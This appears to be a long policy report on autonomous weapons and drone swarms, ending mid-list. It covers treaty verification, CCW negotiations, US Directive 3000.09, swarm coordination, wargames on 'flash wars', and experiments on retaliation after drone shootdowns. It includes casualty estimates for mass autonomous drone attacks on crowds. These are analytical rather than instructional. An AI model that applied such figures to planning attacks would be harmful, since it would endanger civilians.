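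Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful and identifying the individual object to be attacked. Before launch, a commander can decide that a certain type of rocket launcher is a lawful target and study how often the software recognises one correctly. But only the drone can gather information about the launcher in front of it. If it has no communications link, this part of what the law calls verification will happen inside the machine or not at all.

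This is awkward for anyone who holds that a machine may never make a legal assessment. The best solution is to limit such drones to targets where identifying the object is nearly enough to establish that attacking it is lawful. A rocket launcher meets that condition, but a white van does not, because whether it is a lawful target depends on how it is used. A careful lawyer could derive the same limit from the existing rule on precautions. A treaty that stated the limit would save commanders from having to derive it and make it harder for a less careful lawyer to reach a different answer.

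Verification is a separate problem, because a government that obeyed a ban on owning these weapons would have no good way to find out whether its enemy did. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a drone's frame, camera or computer whether its software searches for targets. The owner could also remove the program before the inspection and reload it afterwards. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, inspectors would need to see the code, and Turkey has already said that nothing in the September report should require states to share it.

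States have accepted treaties with weak checks before. The CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, agreed in 1995, has no inspectors, and armies have largely respected it. But blinding lasers offered a modest advantage, while autonomy could let drones keep working when their signals are jammed, so states would be more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons.

Rules on use are easier to check than rules on ownership, because an attack happens at a particular place and time and sometimes leaves a computer in the wreckage. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the computer was not encrypted, and computers recovered from future attacks may be.

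### Military need

The strongest military argument for autonomy is that jamming can cut a pilot's link to a drone as it nears the target. An army that faces jamming and is short of soldiers could use drones that find their own targets to hold ground it would otherwise lose. Giving up these drones while the enemy kept them would be a real sacrifice. Autonomy also allows a faster response, which matters particularly in defence against mass attacks, when a person may have no time to approve each shot.

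Human Rights Watch replies that even the expected military advantages could create unjustifiable risks. That is too general to convince a commander under attack. Asking what he would lose under each proposed rule is more useful. He would lose little from a ban on unpredictable weapons, since he doesn't want a drone that might attack his own trucks. Limits on area and time would prevent him from attacking some targets, but would also reduce the danger to his own troops.

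The ban on targeting people would restrict a commander the most, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine. He could no longer send drones to hunt infantry without anyone watching, but he could still use pilots, fibre-optic drones and terminal guidance to attack soldiers whom a person has chosen. The loss is therefore smaller than the phrase "a ban on killer robots" suggests, although it would grow if jamming of pilots' video improved or pilots became scarce.

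The disagreement over predictability is harder to resolve than it appears from the wording. According to United Nations records, In den Bosch told delegates that the terms remained a problem for some states and were "a crucial condition" for others. No one can predict exactly which truck a searching drone will attack, but a commander can know, for example, that it hits the wrong kind of vehicle two times in a hundred in daylight and that nobody has tested it in fog. A workable rule would require commanders to have such figures for the conditions in which they plan to use the drone. In den Bosch later summarised the agreed text as requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is close to such a rule but sets no acceptable error rate.

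### American policy

The United States has no law against autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. In August 2026, Sari still cited the January 2023 version of the directive as current.

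The directive also covers non-lethal weapons and guided munitions that can select targets automatically, according to the text published with comments by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute. But some weapons do not need the senior review, including those that the Pentagon classes as "semi-autonomous". These engage only individual targets or specific groups that a person has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Examples include fire-and-forget missiles and drones with simple terminal guidance.

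The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that a person has selected, whereas the CCW expert group asked what a weapon is *capable* of. A drone that can search by itself but that its makers intend for use with a pilot could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the CCW definition. If the United States accepted the CCW definition for its own reviews, senior officials might have to review more drones. It has not said that it will, and a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress because it is policy, not statute.

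The American AI company Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

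### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

The UN General Assembly, where a majority can carry a resolution, has backed action by wide margins. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later, it adopted another by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which set up consultations in New York open to all UN members. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5. Russia opposed all three. The United States supported the first two but voted against the third.

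These resolutions are not binding. They show that most governments want rules, but voting for more talks commits a government to little, and many of the states that voted in favor have no autonomous weapons to give up.

The CCW has 128 parties, including the main military powers, and takes decisions by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they gave the expert group three years to formulate "elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument. The group met for 30 days in all. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final report understated the progress made but was a good enough basis for negotiations.

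The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Peru had called for a ban as early as 2016, but its ambassador was the designated chair of the committee on the subject and had promised to be impartial.

The European states wanted different things. Austria insisted on a mandate to negotiate and said that another round of discussion would solve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was open to combining it with non-binding parts. France could accept negotiations but was willing to settle for a mandate that everyone supported. Britain avoided the word "negotiate" at the preparatory meeting and stressed preserving consensus.

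The United States had asked in September for a multiyear mandate, with more meetings and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. At the conference, it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted. Campaigners called the mandate watered down and blamed Russia and the United States. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban. It also quotes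 the Swiss foreign ministry, which welcomed the result as "a significant step forward".

Both reactions are fair. The experts, who were previously asked to list what an instrument might contain, must now draft it. The timetable is much shorter than the one the United States proposed, while the states that wanted a treaty did not get the word "negotiate" or any promise about its legal force. The next decision will also need consensus, so Russia or any other party can still block a binding text in 2028.

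Supporters of a treaty have other options. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference to consider a new protocol. Willing states could also write their own treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though South Africa and India warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere. A separate treaty could contain both of the ICRC's bans, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out. Ukraine might too, because it would find it hard to give up a weapon while Russia is testing it on Ukrainian cities.

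## What do swarms change?

A swarm lets one person attack with many drones at once, which leaves that person less time to judge each target and a defender less time to judge each incoming drone. The best-documented combat uses and live-fire tests have involved three or four drones, although China says that one soldier can control more than 200. The larger fears, that swarms could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb or start a war by accident, are based on arguments and wargames rather than on what swarms have done so far.

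### How a swarm coordinates

Six drones attacking four trucks need a way to assign targets, avoid collisions and send another drone if a truck survives. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks lists four possible arrangements, from most to least centralised.

Under central control, one computer tracks every drone and sends each one commands. This is precise, but each extra drone uses more radio capacity. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on tiny drones, cites one such system that has flown up to 49 quadcopters in dense formation. Light shows fly more than 3,000, but those drones follow routes computed in advance, so they make very few decisions in flight.

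In a hierarchy, some drones are squad leaders and pass orders to the rest. Shooting down a leader may stop its whole squad unless another drone can take over. Drones can also decide among themselves by voting or bidding. For example, the drone that is closest to a truck and has enough battery left might make the best bid and attack it.

The least centralised swarms have no leader or shared plan, and each drone reacts to its neighbours. For *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten quadcopters outdoors, each responding to only two others by matching their direction and moving towards them. The researchers could adjust the strength of both responses. The drones flew one way when matching was strong and milled about when it was weak. The group reacted most readily when matching was at an intermediate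 strength. When an eleventh drone flew at the group, the ten turned together, spread out and lined up again within seconds. In simulations, a group of 20 needed substantially stronger matching to stay in order, so a design that works for ten drones may fail for a hundred.

If defenders shoot down one drone in a large salvo, its target survives unless the planners assigned a spare, whereas a swarm can send another drone to the same target. The difference may be small for people under attack. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025) that the word "swarm" has no legal significance. He writes that no rule forbids overwhelming force in war as long as the attack distinguishes military targets from civilians.

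### What armies have shown so far

Israel reportedly used the first true drone swarm in combat, against Hamas in Gaza in 2021. In Ukraine, troops have used swarm software from a company called Swarmer. A typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two that drop small bombs. The operator sets the search area and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video, and the software works out when each bomber acts. The company has tested the software with up to 25 drones.

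The US military flew what it called its first armed swarm on American soil on 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes one drone leading three others to a column of inflatable tanks, where they exploded almost together. A single operator commanded the drones, and the targets could not fire back. The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm* reports that the operator assigned the objectives, while software from the company Auterion handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. A defence official did not say whether or how the test used AI.

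Larger groups have mostly flown unarmed, or in tests that outsiders cannot check. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes ten quadcopters sending video to troops. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in a test by a military university. Two months later, the EurAsian Times (2026) described a Chinese system in which one operator could control up to 96. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show how many targets the operator could examine.

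Western armies are catching up. In June 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers flew swarms over Salisbury Plain in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the drones "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". Singsit's *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (2026) reports that in November the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles in a live-fire exercise in Germany.

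### One person, many targets

Controlling many drones in flight is becoming easy because software does most of the flying, but judging many targets is still hard. If 20 drones each find a possible target in the same minute, their operator has three seconds to judge each one.

In an early British Army trial, one operator handled four drones by giving each its own task on a tablet, or six with a system that created autonomous missions. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) consider direct control of each drone both impossible and counterproductive beyond small numbers. They think people have to direct the swarm as a whole.

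That need not mean letting the software choose targets. A commander can pick the targets before launch, as the Camp Blanding crew could with a row of tanks. The drones can also circle while a person approves attacks one at a time. But at ten seconds each, 200 approvals take more than 33 minutes, longer than most small quadcopters can fly carrying an explosive charge. An army that wants all 200 to strike together must let the operator either approve specific targets in batches or approve only a type of target and an area, which leaves the software to choose the particular targets.

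Drones in a swarm may also all make the same mistake if they run the same program. If the program mistakes combine harvesters for rocket launchers, every drone may attack them, whereas human pilots will make different errors and some will recognise the harvesters. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also found no general method for explaining how the rules in each drone produce the behaviour of the whole swarm. Repeated tests of a single drone are therefore a poor substitute for testing the swarm together.

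The trial on Salisbury Plain also raised the problem of who is responsible when allies share intelligence. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes how a British swarm's intelligence went to a British server and then immediately to American and Australian ones. The army insists that people remain responsible for what happens, but if a British drone misidentifies a farmhouse and an American one destroys it, investigators will first have to work out which people were responsible.

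### Could swarms be weapons of mass destruction?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the debate about autonomous weapons has focused too much on accidents. His main concern is that nobody needs to supervise each weapon. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) points out that a million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them. If drones could find and kill people by themselves, a handful of people could launch a million. Russell (2022) speculates that a shipping container could hold that many tiny drones, each with just enough explosive to kill one person at close range. The people who launched such a swarm could direct it to kill all the men in a city, or all the members of an ethnic group, and it would leave the buildings standing.

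Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which unknown attackers use such drones to massacre students and politicians. Paul Scharre called it "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre disputed: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

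Nine years later, some of Scharre's objections have held up better than others. Governments now buy small lethal drones by the million, though for use against armies, and dozens of armed groups have drones of some kind. Defences exist but let many drones through. His doubt about terrorists still looks sound, because a group that can buy 20 quadcopters is far from being able to build, store and launch 20,000 unnoticed. Scharre noted in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that the two sides largely agreed about what the technology could do but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react.

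Physical limits also constrain swarms. A million drones in a 40-foot container would each have about as much room as a table-tennis ball. Drones that small fly for only a few minutes, so somebody would have to open the container close to the victims, and a closed door would stop most of the drones. The World Economic Forum (2022) noted that full autonomy still required quadcopters about 50 cm across, although special-purpose chips could shrink them to a few centimetres. Larger drones fly further and carry more, but a container holds far fewer of them. Jamming is less effective against autonomous swarms than against piloted drones. It can disrupt coordination by breaking the links between drones, but each may still attack alone.

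Figures from the war in Ukraine allow a rough estimate of how many people a large drone attack could kill or seriously wound. Ukraine's estimated output for 2026 averages about 700,000 FPVs a month. In September, by Ukraine's own count, its drones killed or seriously wounded about one Russian soldier for every 20 FPVs made. Many FPVs attack vehicles, fail or stay in storage, and soldiers know how to hide, so an attacker would need fewer drones per victim against an unsuspecting crowd. Even at the Ukrainian rate, a million drones would kill or seriously wound some 50,000 people. They would cost at least $350 million at the price of the cheapest FPV, which terrorists could not afford but many states easily could. The main obstacle to such an attack today is the need for pilots, and Russell is right that autonomy would remove it.

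Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone swarms, wants governments to classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that swarms can grow past any casualty threshold a definition might set. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and he says 2,018 drones with bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. He also considers such swarms inherently unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Classification would bring them under the treaties that keep weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of orbit, and it could justify sanctions or military intervention against a government that used them.

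Neither reason quite supports calling swarms weapons of mass destruction. Artillery can also exceed any threshold if an army fires enough shells, yet it isn't classed that way. Two cooperating drones would meet Kallenborn's definition of a swarm, but he accepts that using two against a military base in wartime should probably not prompt intervention. He also concedes that software can recognise targets more easily at sea, where warships look different from ferries. He acknowledges that defenders could hang nets or use anti-drone weapons, although attackers could adapt. In a longer study, he concludes that swarms could cause mass casualties but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent.

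Russell fears that swarms will be able to pick out the people an attacker wants to kill, while Kallenborn fears that they will be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The same weapon can pose both dangers. Its software might identify adult men fairly reliably but be unable to distinguish the soldiers among them, and those errors would not deter a government planning a massacre. Both dangers are reasons to restrict autonomous attacks on people, whatever the size of the swarm.

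Russell has discussed a narrower compromise, which would ban small anti-personnel autonomous weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. It has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The great powers could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell sees drawbacks, including a likely black market and constant pressure from manufacturers to lower the limit. It has also become harder to persuade states to accept the compromise since 2022. Small drones were a minor weapon for most armies at that time, but a minimum high enough to exclude first-person-view (FPV) drones would now restrict one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine.

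### A hundred drones in two minutes

Defenders had automated some weapons long before small drones became common. Some armoured vehicles carry automated systems that shoot down anti-tank rockets, which may arrive within a second of launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses another example, the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that serves as a warship's last defence. The paper cites the argument that faster fighting will leave people too little time to react, and says a human supervisor meant to be a safeguard can become a liability.

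Suppose 100 drones reach a military base within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to decide whether to fire at each. She can make 12 decisions in that time, so the other 88 drones arrive before she has considered them, even if every shot she approves hits. The table compares this attack with one by 1,000 drones, also lasting two minutes.

| | 100 drones | 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
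| Decisions by one operator | 12 | 12 |
| Operators needed to decide on every drone | 9 | 84 |
| Drones that get through if defences stop 90% | 10 | 100 |
| Share that defences must stop to let only 10 through | 90% | 99% |

Nine operators might cope with the smaller attack if each took a separate section of sky, but nobody is going to keep 84 on duty at every base. The assumed 90 per cent figure is generous for the larger attack, because guns need reloading and interceptors run out. The Chinese military commentator Wang Yunfei, quoted in the EurAsian Times, describes sending drones in several waves and from several directions to exhaust the defences in this way.

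Automation can speed up the decision to fire, but a large swarm can still get many drones past the defense. Even if software approved every shot instantly, 100 of the 1,000 drones would get through. The damage would depend on what they hit. Ten small charges might do little to a concrete bunker, but they could destroy ten parked aircraft.

Most real attacks leave more time. Russia launched 1,567 drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, an average of about one every two minutes. They did not arrive evenly, but they flew towards targets across the whole country, and an operator could still authorise many of the interceptions one by one. An operator can also approve a group with a single decision, for example after confirming that a cluster of 50 objects is coming from enemy territory and that no friendly aircraft are nearby. Full automation is hardest to avoid in the last few seconds before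 a drone reaches its target.

### When an automatic defence hits the wrong target

Russell exempts anti-missile systems from a ban on lethal autonomous weapons because they target missiles, not people. This distinction makes sense as long as the system's target is in fact a missile.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for that type of missile were too broad and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was tracking a ballistic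 missile that did not exist. The crew readied the launchers without realising that doing so in automatic mode would make them fire.

A US Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, which gave some 60 Patriot units many chances to make a mistake. Even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The same would be true of an automatic gun that monitored the sky beside an airport every day for ten years.

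More recent disasters show that a person's approval does not prevent such errors. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, which had been defending against Houthi drones and missiles, shot down a US Navy jet returning to its aircraft carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. In each case, people decided to fire. Human approval may add little if the person has only ten seconds to decide and sees only the computer's label for the target.

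An automatic defence against machines therefore needs some, but not all, of the limits proposed for weapons that attack people. A ban on targeting people would not prohibit a gun that fires only at small quadcopters, which cannot carry anyone. If the gun misidentifies one, the usual harm is the loss of someone's drone. The danger grows with the size of the target, because a system that shoots at Shaheds could mistake a light aircraft for one. A system that fires at anything large enough to carry a crew should have much tighter limits on where and when it operates, and an operator who can check for friendly and civilian flights before switching it on.

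Even against the smallest drones, automatic defences need limits on where they can fire, because bullets that miss can hit people on the ground. A ship's crew at sea can leave its gun on automatic with little risk to bystanders, while the defenders of a base in a town may have to use nets, jamming or interceptor drones and accept that more attackers get through. The most important limit is on what the system may do after it destroys a drone. Destroying an incoming drone is defence against a machine, but if the same software then fires at the pilot's estimated position, it is attacking a person and should have to meet the stricter rules for such attacks.

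### Could automatic systems set each other off?

Suppose two hostile navies both let their weapons fire automatically. One navy's drone strays too close to the other's ship, the ship shoots it down, and the first navy's software responds by firing at the ship. Within minutes they could be at war without anyone deciding to fight. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for such feared conflicts, which would resemble the flash crashes that trading programs have caused in stock markets. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity" and Americans about "hyperwar", in which fighting outpaces human control.

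The best-known evidence is a wargame that the American research institute RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It pitted China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of those systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising attempts to de-escalate.

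The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, has published an account of the moves. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and China only watched. China then followed an AI system's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths. China retaliated with a mass missile attack on their fleets.

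In this account, escalation came from a move that the other side could not interpret and from attacks on uncrewed craft that may have seemed low-risk, not from the automatic missile defences. RAND judged escalation least likely where people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, and most likely where the reverse was true. That is plausible, but it comes from one game, in which human players had to guess how future machines would behave.

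Later games have mostly examined what people do after an accident. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese general in a game run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. Keating's team took what it considered a cautious approach to an AI-enabled system, which then malfunctioned and killed Americans on a ship. The United States began joint naval patrols with Taiwan and came close to an alliance with it. The malfunction was scripted, so the game doesn't show how likely one is. The escalation that followed took days and involved politicians, so it was quite unlike a flash war.

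An earlier game by Hoover and CNAS, set in the South China Sea, dealt with prevention. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* explains that existing rules for ships and aircraft often make no sense for uncrewed ones because, for example, they require a lookout on board. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, wants the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses. Shugart thinks they would give up little, because they would probably program their craft to follow such rules anyway.

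Autonomous weapons could also make deliberate wars more likely. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses a mathematical model of a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, such weapons can make war more tempting by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefit of fighting. The author says none of these effects is guaranteed, and found that robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention.

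Experience may reduce the danger of accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that people will defer less to AI systems as they learn how the systems fail. It argues that stability between nuclear powers will still depend mainly on whether each side could strike back after a nuclear attack.

No known war has begun with two automatic systems firing at each other. For such an exchange to escalate automatically, both sides would have to let software retaliate as well as defend. A gun that shoots only at objects approaching its own ship stops firing when they stop coming. Governments can therefore automate their last line of defence and still cut most of the risk of a flash war by requiring a person to order any shot at the ship, base or crew that launched the drones.

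## Does shooting down a drone lead to escalation?

Shooting down a surveillance drone rarely leads to escalation by itself, and is less likely to do so than shooting down a crewed aircraft. American experiments and several real incidents support this. There is much less evidence about other countries, and very little about drones that carry explosives. Soldiers shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft, so drones could make incidents more common but each one less dangerous.

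### Why losing a drone may provoke less retaliation

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a drone than when it loses a crewed aircraft. He accepts that drones make it easier to use force, which underlies the common fear that leaders who risk no pilots will start more wars.

The first reason is that a drone is a smaller loss. Governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, for example by destroying the missiles the enemy used, and they accept more risk when they have lost more. An American Predator drone cost about $4 million, while a comparable crewed plane, the MC-12, cost $17 million and carried four people. The second reason is that hardly anyone wants revenge for a machine, whereas people do want revenge for dead airmen, and angry people take greater risks.

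A government can also deny losing a drone more easily, because the enemy has no prisoner to show. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. Lin-Greenberg says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) the summit would very likely have continued if the U-2 had been a drone, because neither government would have wanted to discuss the incident.

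The argument applies to crises short of war in which a drone replaces a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them.

### Seven teams, two kinds of aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested the argument in autumn 2017 with 28 people who had military experience (*Game of Drones*, 2019). He divided them at random into seven teams, each playing the same US military planning cell. The teams had half an hour to draft a response to an attack by Katunia, an invented country in a border dispute with an American ally, Dakastan.

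In the scenario, a Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a protest at the United Nations, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Two left the wreckage where it was, a third asked for it back, and the fourth would recover or destroy it only "if easy".

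Of the three teams that lost a crew, one chose to bomb aircraft hangars, another chose to bomb a single missile site, and the third planned to strike any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of these teams sent troops into Katunia for the remains, although they knew this could make the crisis worse.

The discussions also differed in tone. A member of one drone team joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while a colonel whose team had lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off". But the evidence that anger influenced the teams is weaker than the evidence that cost did. All the teams talked mostly about deterring the next attack, and nobody spoke explicitly of vengeance. The drone teams also worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. His 2019 dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, reports that one of them agreed to destroy the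 missile site before changing its mind.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical analysis, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a clean split. If exactly three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, a random draw would have given the crewed aircraft to those three only once in 35 times. The games cannot show how large the effect is, or whether the players were reacting to an attack on a crewed aircraft or to four deaths.

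### When the pilot survives

To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. Some read that the enemy had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. Each officer chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site that had fired. On average, officers chose the mildest responses after the loss of a drone and stronger ones after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

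The dissertation gives detailed figures from smaller samples of officers and a larger sample of the American public. In the survey scenarios, the enemy shot down either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2 in international airspace. The figures below for the public combine the answers about weak and strong enemies.

| Loss | Officers choosing an airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike or show of force | Public choosing an airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike or show of force |
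|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

Only 78 officers took part, so the small differences in their answers mean little. For example, the gap between 21 and 32 per cent is two officers in a group of 19. The public sample of 1,609 is more informative. In that sample, twice as many people wanted an airstrike after a pilot's rescue as after the loss of a drone, although nobody had died in either case.

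Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that officers treat the pilot's survival as luck. The officers may also have considered the aircraft's price. A pilot's death matters too, since support for an airstrike was highest in both groups when the pilot died.

### Do other people answer the same way?

CNAS had asked a similar question in 2016 for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. It asked 259 Americans recruited online to imagine that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute and had lost an aircraft. If the lost aircraft was a drone, 23 per cent approved of shooting down the next military aircraft the rival sent into the disputed area, compared with 64 per cent if the lost aircraft was crewed. A separate group of 656 people, many of them with military experience or professional knowledge of drones, gave very similar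 answers.

The 263 Indians in the survey were also somewhat more willing to retaliate for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sample this size could miss a small difference, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the 41 points among the Americans, so the effect in India was either much weaker or absent. The Indians were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a drone. CNAS suggests that people used to clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may accept retaliation for smaller attacks.

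This is a serious limit, because drone incidents matter most between countries such as nuclear-armed neighbours with a disputed border. About 100 of the CNAS experts lived outside the United States and answered much as the Americans did. But CNAS recruited them by email, the web and social media, so they may have little in common with the officers who would advise a foreign government in a crisis.

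Newer work has not filled this gap. *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) reports experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany, but they were about support for carrying out drone strikes, not reactions to losing a drone. Lin-Greenberg has called for more wargames with players from other countries and with civilian officials, who usually make the final decision.

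Military experience may also narrow the difference between how people respond to the downing of a drone and of a crewed aircraft. In the CNAS survey, people who had served in the armed forces were more willing than others to retaliate when a drone was shot down, but no more willing when the aircraft was crewed. They may have been more inclined to see the attack itself as hostile, whether or not anyone died.

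For CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* (2018), researchers discussed four scenarios with current and former officials and drone operators. The scenarios involved large American drones watching militants in Afghanistan, supporting French troops in Africa, patrolling near China, and pursuing terrorists in Pakistan after its government had forbidden strikes. Most participants initially said the United States would respond to an attack on a drone as it would to an attack on a crewed aircraft. This matches American policy, which gives both the same legal status.

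As the discussion went on, participants in CSIS's study began to distinguish drones from crewed aircraft. They saw drones as less provocative and less risky to lose, but disagreed about how to respond to an attack on one. The study has no control group and no count of answers, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments of what officers would do, but it is better evidence that they haven't settled the question in advance. A rival that shoots down an American drone because the last incident drew little response may therefore get a different response from the next commander.

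### Turkey, Russia and two shootdowns in 2015

Two incidents on Turkey's border with Syria allow a rough real-world comparison. In the first, on 16 October 2015, Turkish jets shot down a drone that had entered Turkey. It fell three kilometres inside the border after three warnings went unanswered, according to the Turkish military's statement in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish jets shot down drone near Syrian border*. Defense One's *Did NATO Forces Just Down a Russian Drone Over Turkey?* (2015) reported that photographs appeared to show the wreck of an Orlan-10, a small Russian surveillance drone. Russia's defence ministry replied that all its drones were operating "as planned", and Russia took no visible action against Turkey.

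On 24 November, Turkish jets shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Its two crew members ejected, and rebels on the ground shot one of them dead as he parachuted. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels, attacked a Turkish supply convoy in Syria and sent a warship with long-range air defences to the area. It also imposed sanctions and acted to stop Russian tourists from visiting Turkey.

Russia clearly reacted more strongly to the loss of the jet, but more than the presence of a crew differed:

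- **Ownership.** Russia never admitted that the drone was its own, so it had no public loss to avenge. It could not have disowned the bomber or its crew.
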